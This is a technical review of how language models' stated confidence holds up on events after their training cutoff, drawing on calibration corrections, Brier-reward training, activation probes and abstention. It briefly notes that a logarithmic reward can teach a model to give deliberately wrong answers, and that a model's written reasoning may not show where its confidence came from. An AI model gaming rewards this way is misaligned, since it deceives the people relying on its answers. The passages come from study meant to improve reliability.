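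The comparison favours the detector, because "known" here means taught to the system. The detector could search the taught concepts, but teaching didn't change the language model's weights. A real place that nobody had taught the system would count as new even if the model had read about it thousands of times. Mouchon attributes the lowest AUROC, 0.292, to the model being as sure of invented concepts as of real ones, but equal confidence would give 0.5. A score below that means the model was usually more confident about the untaught concepts, which suggests that the two groups differed in some other way.

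The result shows that a program can reliably check whether something is in a list, which is useful but doesn't show that it can detect what a language model doesn't know. A detector like this would also miss changed facts unless its store had dates. For example, "Who governs Pennsylvania?" matches old text very closely, so it would get a low novelty score, and the system would prompt the model to answer confidently even if the governor had changed.

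### Do models represent events as lying after their cutoff?

Some behaviour suggests that models can tell whether an event falls before or after their cutoff. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of nearly all economic facts dated after its cutoff, and models tend to switch from past to future tense for dates close to the end of their training text. In both cases the question or sentence gave a date. It is harder to find out whether a model detects that a particular fact may be out of date.

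The best evidence comes from a classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained on models' activations. It gives low scores to posts that last changed hands well before a model's cutoff, and its average score rises for changes close to the cutoff or after it. Part of its performance comes from the year in the question. When the test included questions about years before the cutoff, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98, because a late year suggests that the answer has changed. The main results use only years after the cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.09 on average.

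The remaining signal generalizes across kinds of post. In a larger version with 18 kinds of fact, a classifier trained on 17 and tested on the one left out had an average AUROC of 0.82. The signal also reflects more than the names of former office-holders. When a model named someone who had left the post before the cutoff, the score was higher if the post had changed hands again since the cutoff than if it hadn't.

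This signal has little to do with the model's uncertainty. Elbadry and colleagues trained two more classifiers, one for whether the answer was correct and one for whether the model was unsure. Both used directions in the activations that were almost perpendicular to the direction for changed facts. This is weak evidence on its own, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two other results are stronger evidence. Removing both directions lowered the AUROC for changed facts by no more than 0.002, and the correlations between scores for changed facts and for uncertainty had an absolute value of at most 0.20.

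These models, whose training cutoffs run from September 2022 to June 2024, therefore contain information about which facts are likely to be out of date, but their uncertainty hardly reflects it. Similar classifiers can also improve forecasts. But the models may never use this information, because a classifier can detect a pattern in activations that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers could test this by strengthening the pattern for changed facts while a model answers and checking whether its stated confidence falls. Elbadry and colleagues altered activations in some experiments, but along a different direction from the one their classifier uses.

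## Can training or later correction make confidence hold up on new events?

A model's activations can contain better information about its reliability than the confidence it states. Developers have therefore tried correcting the stated confidence afterwards, training the model to state it more accurately, and reading confidence from the activations. All these methods learn from questions with known answers, so they can do very well on similar questions and still fail on questions about new events.

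### Rescaling the numbers

The cheapest correction leaves the model alone and changes only the numbers it gives. Platt scaling, which some tournament entrants use, does this with two constants. Temperature scaling needs only one, T, which divides the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)):

corrected p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Platt scaling can also move all the probabilities up or down, which helps if a model's probabilities are too high overall. Isotonic regression is more flexible and maps the original probabilities to corrected ones using a step function that never decreases. None of these methods can move a less confident answer above a more confident one, so they barely help a user pick out the right answers.

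In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that newer networks had become overconfident, probably because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling corrected this surprisingly well on image and text classifiers, but like Platt scaling, it assumes that later data resemble the data used to fit it.

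Suppose a model gave 90% confidence to all its answers last year and was right 75% of the time. The log-odds are 2.20 for 90% and 1.10 for 75%, so dividing by a temperature of 2 makes the model's confidence match its accuracy. This year the model still gives 90%, which the correction turns into 75%.

| This year's accuracy | Brier score, uncorrected | Brier score, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, as before | 0.210 | 0.188 |
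| 60%, because more facts have changed | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| 90%, because the questions are easier | 0.090 | 0.113 |

If accuracy falls to 60%, lowering the model's confidence from 90% to 75% still helps, but leaves it overconfident by 15 points. If accuracy rises to 90%, the original confidence was right and the correction makes the model underconfident by 15 points.

Confidence is easier to correct after some changes than others, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out the standard conditions for doing so. If only the mix of questions has changed, developers can give more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones, provided similar questions still have the same chance of each answer. If only the base rate has changed, they can adjust for that. Neither condition holds when a state replaces its governor, because the same question now has a different answer.

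### Corrections under changing conditions

The early evidence comes mostly from images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, to photographs at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) on clean or slightly distorted photographs, but the error rose a lot as the distortion increased, though temperature scaling was still better than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits were also highly confident when classifying images that weren't digits.

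Blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so these tests don't cover facts that change. They do show that a good result on familiar data is weak evidence of a good result on unfamiliar data, and newer work supports this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear satellite images and tested it on cloudy ones, where one model's expected calibration error (ECE) went from 0.400 to 0.403.

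Corrections sometimes keep working on later data. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), ranges that should have contained 90% of later values in a Seattle dataset contained 77%. A correction fitted on the earliest data raised this to 91%.

The time since training may also be a poor guide to how much correction a model needs. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied models that predict clicks on adverts. In one test, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth, so a correction fitted on the first day would have raised the forecasts just before they became too high. Refitting on recent data usually helped where a model was badly calibrated, but sometimes did harm.

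Fresh data are harder to get for forecasts than for clicks. Estimating how often a model's answers given with 90% confidence are right, to within 10 percentage points, takes about 70 such answers to questions that have resolved. Questions about next year won't resolve until then, and conditions may have changed again by that time.

### A corrector that reads the question

Rescaling makes the same correction to every 70% forecast, whether it is about an election or a product launch. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai and colleagues trained a small language model, with about a billion weights, to correct another model's forecast based on both the question and the original forecast. They call it the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator.

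Instead of a single probability, it gives a distribution over possible probabilities. In the simplest version this is a Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β, and the corrected forecast is its mean:

corrected p = α / (α + β)

The spread of the distribution represents uncertainty about the probability itself. Training on outcomes alone can't produce the right spread, because a Beta(30, 20) and a Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60% and so score the same on any yes-or-no outcome, although the second is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match the range of human forecasts on each question. For Polymarket, which doesn't publish individual forecasts, they used the movement of the market price.

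The training questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket and resolved before April 2025. The questions used to fit the simpler corrections resolved between April and July 2025. The test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training cutoff. A further test used a different source, with 3,208 Kalshi questions that resolved after August 2025. The table shows the ECE for two Qwen3 models.

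| Method | 32B, same sites | 32B, Kalshi | 8B, same sites | 8B, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.146 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.061 |

The simple corrections kept working over several months on the same sites but made calibration worse on Kalshi. A likely reason is that yes outcomes were more common on Kalshi, at 40% of the questions in Nel's sample, compared with 17% of the test questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. If the questions used for fitting were similar to the test questions, fitting would have produced corrections that lower forecasts, and these would have lowered the Kalshi forecasts too far.

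When only the base rate changes, adding the difference in log-odds between the new rate and the old one corrects the forecasts. If the rate rises from 17% to 40%, this adds about 1.18 to each forecast's log-odds, which turns a forecast of 20% into 45%. But the correction requires the new base rate, which nobody knows while the questions are still open.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator did much better on Kalshi, perhaps because it uses a question's wording to identify kinds of event that happen more often. This is the best result here for a correction on unfamiliar questions, but it is modest because the corrected forecasts contain little information. Always forecasting 17% on the first test set would give a Brier score of about 0.14, while the calibrator scored 0.133 with the larger Qwen model and 0.125 with Claude Sonnet 4. Dai and colleagues left out sport, weather and cryptocurrency, and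 filtered the Kalshi questions in a similar way, so the two sources differ less than they might have.

### Why a reward for being right isn't enough

Developers can also train the model itself to state its confidence more accurately. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same reward as a hesitant wrong guess. The model also gets more reward on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance, because a guess is sometimes right.

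Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer now costs 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.30 at 55%. If an answer is right with probability a, the average reward is

a − a(1 − q)² − (1 − a)q² = a² − (q − a)²

The last term is zero only when q equals a, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. An answer that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, and 0.24 if it states 95%. The highest average reward for an answer is a², which grows with a, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

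Some scores that favour honesty can still reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence gets an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues note that this can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. This can't happen on yes-or-no forecasts, because the model gives only the probability of yes and can't choose an easier answer to be judged on.

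This argument doesn't guarantee calibration after the cutoff, because the a in the formula is the success rate on the training questions, and the reward trains the model to match that rate. *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, distinguishes two gaps. The reporting gap is the difference between the best forecast possible from what a model has read and the forecast it states. The information gap comes from evidence the model never found. A well-chosen reward can close the reporting gap, but the information gap closes only if the model also finds better evidence.

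Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets, including ones on trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | ECE, same kind of question | ECE, other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
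| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy was about the same with either reward. The Brier reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions and roughly halved it on unfamiliar ones, whereas the ordinary reward increased miscalibration on unfamiliar questions. The improvement therefore partly transfers, but the calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still 0.21, seven times the error on familiar ones. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence follows accuracy less closely on questions far from those used in training. None of these tests covered events after a training cutoff.

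### OpenForecaster

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained on questions about news events instead. A language model read about 248,000 articles from June 2023 to April 2025 and wrote up to three questions about each, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Another model removed questions that were unclear or couldn't be settled from the article. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, so this second model rewrote or dropped those. Training on unfiltered questions made the forecasts worse. Filtering left about 52,000 of 745,000 questions, all resolving after 1 January 2024.

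The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on these questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and named the resulting model OpenForecaster. Alibaba doesn't state a training cutoff for Qwen3, but the model usually responds as if 2024 were in the future, so its original training data probably didn't include most of the outcomes. For each question, the researchers gave the model up to five news passages from at least a month before the resolution date.

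The 302 test questions, from May to August 2025, were later than the training data and came from five outlets that weren't in it. Training improved OpenForecaster's accuracy and calibration, and its Brier-type score was better than that of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Calibration also improved on factual and scientific questions unrelated to forecasting.

All the models' scores declined gradually from May to August, though OpenForecaster stayed ahead of the original Qwen model. The models could be given news up to a month before each question resolved, so older news doesn't explain the decline. Their background knowledge was getting older, but the questions may also have become harder, and only 47 were from August. A falling score doesn't show that calibration got worse.

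Training improved some kinds of confidence more than others. In a smaller experiment, training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved answers to open questions, and training only on open questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. OpenForecaster's probabilities became more consistent with each other overall, but it got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. (The text of the paper reports larger gains in consistency than its table, which shows reductions in inconsistency of 15% and 4% on two measures.)

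In outside tests by Dai and colleagues, OpenForecaster had an ECE of 0.084 on the questions from August 2025 to January 2026, about half the original Qwen3 8B's 0.164. On Kalshi, ECE fell much less, from 0.116 to 0.093.

### Other rewards, and a failure on Kalshi

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards for training GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news. All five favour honest probabilities in theory, but their effects on calibration differed. The ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with a Brier reward and 0.043 with a logarithmic one, but only to 0.095 with a reward that mainly distinguishes forecasts near 50%. That reward provides little incentive to lower a 20% forecast to 5%, which matters when most of the events asked about don't happen.

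The training also made the forecasts more informative. Since 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.186 and the Brier-trained model scored 0.165. The ranking of the two best rewards is less certain, because the main comparison used one training run for each, and small differences in overall performance varied between runs.

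The 965 test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so these results don't show how well calibrated the model would be on questions from another source. Turtel and other colleagues had earlier trained Qwen3 32B with a logarithmic reward on 5,120 questions made from news up to January 2025. Dai and colleagues found that this training lowered the ECE from 0.111 to 0.046 on later Metaculus and Polymarket questions, but raised it from 0.097 to 0.159 on Kalshi. Training on real outcomes can therefore fail in the same way as a simple correction.

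All these tests used events that had already resolved. Xu and colleagues say future work needs to include calibration under changing conditions and live evaluation.

### Reading confidence from the activations

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a forecaster's activations give better-calibrated confidence than the number it writes down. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another version of Qwen3 8B trained on Chandak and colleagues' questions. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations whether its answer will prove right.

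On the 302 test questions, the best-calibrated probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Most of the difference came from answers where the model stated high confidence. When it stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

| Questions | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
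|---|---|---|
| Test set, May to August 2025 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe kept its advantage on unfamiliar sources, but on Al Jazeera its error was three times as high as on the test set. Stated confidence also became poor at separating right from wrong Al Jazeera answers, with an AUROC of 0.587. Some of these extra questions lacked the news articles the model usually received, so the change of source may not be the only cause.

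Rescaling the model's stated confidence might have removed much of the probe's advantage on the test set, because the probe separated right from wrong answers no better than stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758). In a mathematics experiment, Sarfati and colleagues did compare a probe with corrected stated confidence, for a model trained to be well calibrated. On unfamiliar problems, the corrected confidence had a slightly lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better.

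The differences were larger for two GLM models that the researchers didn't train further, both from the Chinese company Zhipu. Probes lowered the ECE from 0.287 to 0.054 for one model and from 0.255 to 0.102 for the other, on held-out forecasting questions similar to the ones used to train the probes.

The researchers also found that much of a forecast is fixed before the model starts to reason. They made a larger Eternis model answer immediately and compared those answers with the ones it gave after reasoning. The answers matched on 67% of the test questions, 64% of Al Jazeera questions from late 2025, and 56% of those from early 2026. The model's confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and made the model more committed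 to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

If this is typical, asking a forecaster to think longer about its confidence won't help much, and the written reasoning may not show where the confidence came from. In 23% of the cases where removing one news article clearly changed the forecast, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. But these models were small and trained in one particular way, and in the Metaculus tournament larger models did better with more reasoning.

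### The price of saying "I don't know"

A model could also withhold the answers it is least sure of, but some of them would have been right. We can estimate how many from the results of Sarfati and colleagues, who sorted the test questions into thirds by how widely the larger model spread its probability over different answers before reasoning. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the questions in the most concentrated third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the most spread-out third.

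| Questions withheld | Accuracy of the answers given | Share of all right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0% |
| The most spread-out third | 48% | 12% |
| The two most spread-out thirds | 56% | 48% |

Withholding the first third of answers seems worthwhile, since it removes many errors and few right answers. Withholding the second third raises accuracy by only 8 more points and removes nearly half of all the right answers. Even then, 44% of the remaining answers are wrong, so abstention doesn't make this model reliable.

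Training can make a model abstain too readily. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, gets an average reward of 0.01, barely more than the 0 for writing "Unknown" with zero confidence. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model with this reward, it wrote "Unknown" in about 40% of its answers. They then added a point for being right, which raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.11 and still makes honest confidence the best choice. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and both accuracy and the Brier-type score improved. When the model gives a low-confidence guess instead of abstaining, users can decide for themselves whether to ignore it.

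Abstention also depends on calibration, at least near the threshold for answering. Under Ghosh and colleagues' scoring, a right answer gains one point and an error loses two, so a model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. The answers Eternis-Forecaster gave with 75% confidence would meet that threshold, but only 44% of them were right, so they would lose an average of 0.68 points each.

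A threshold can fail badly when the questions change. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had watched enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, one probe was right only 14% of the time with its old threshold, but 87% with a threshold chosen for the new data. The activations still contained useful information, but finding the right threshold requires labelled examples from the new data.

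If a model names a former governor with as much confidence as a current one, no confidence threshold will separate the facts that have changed from those that haven't.
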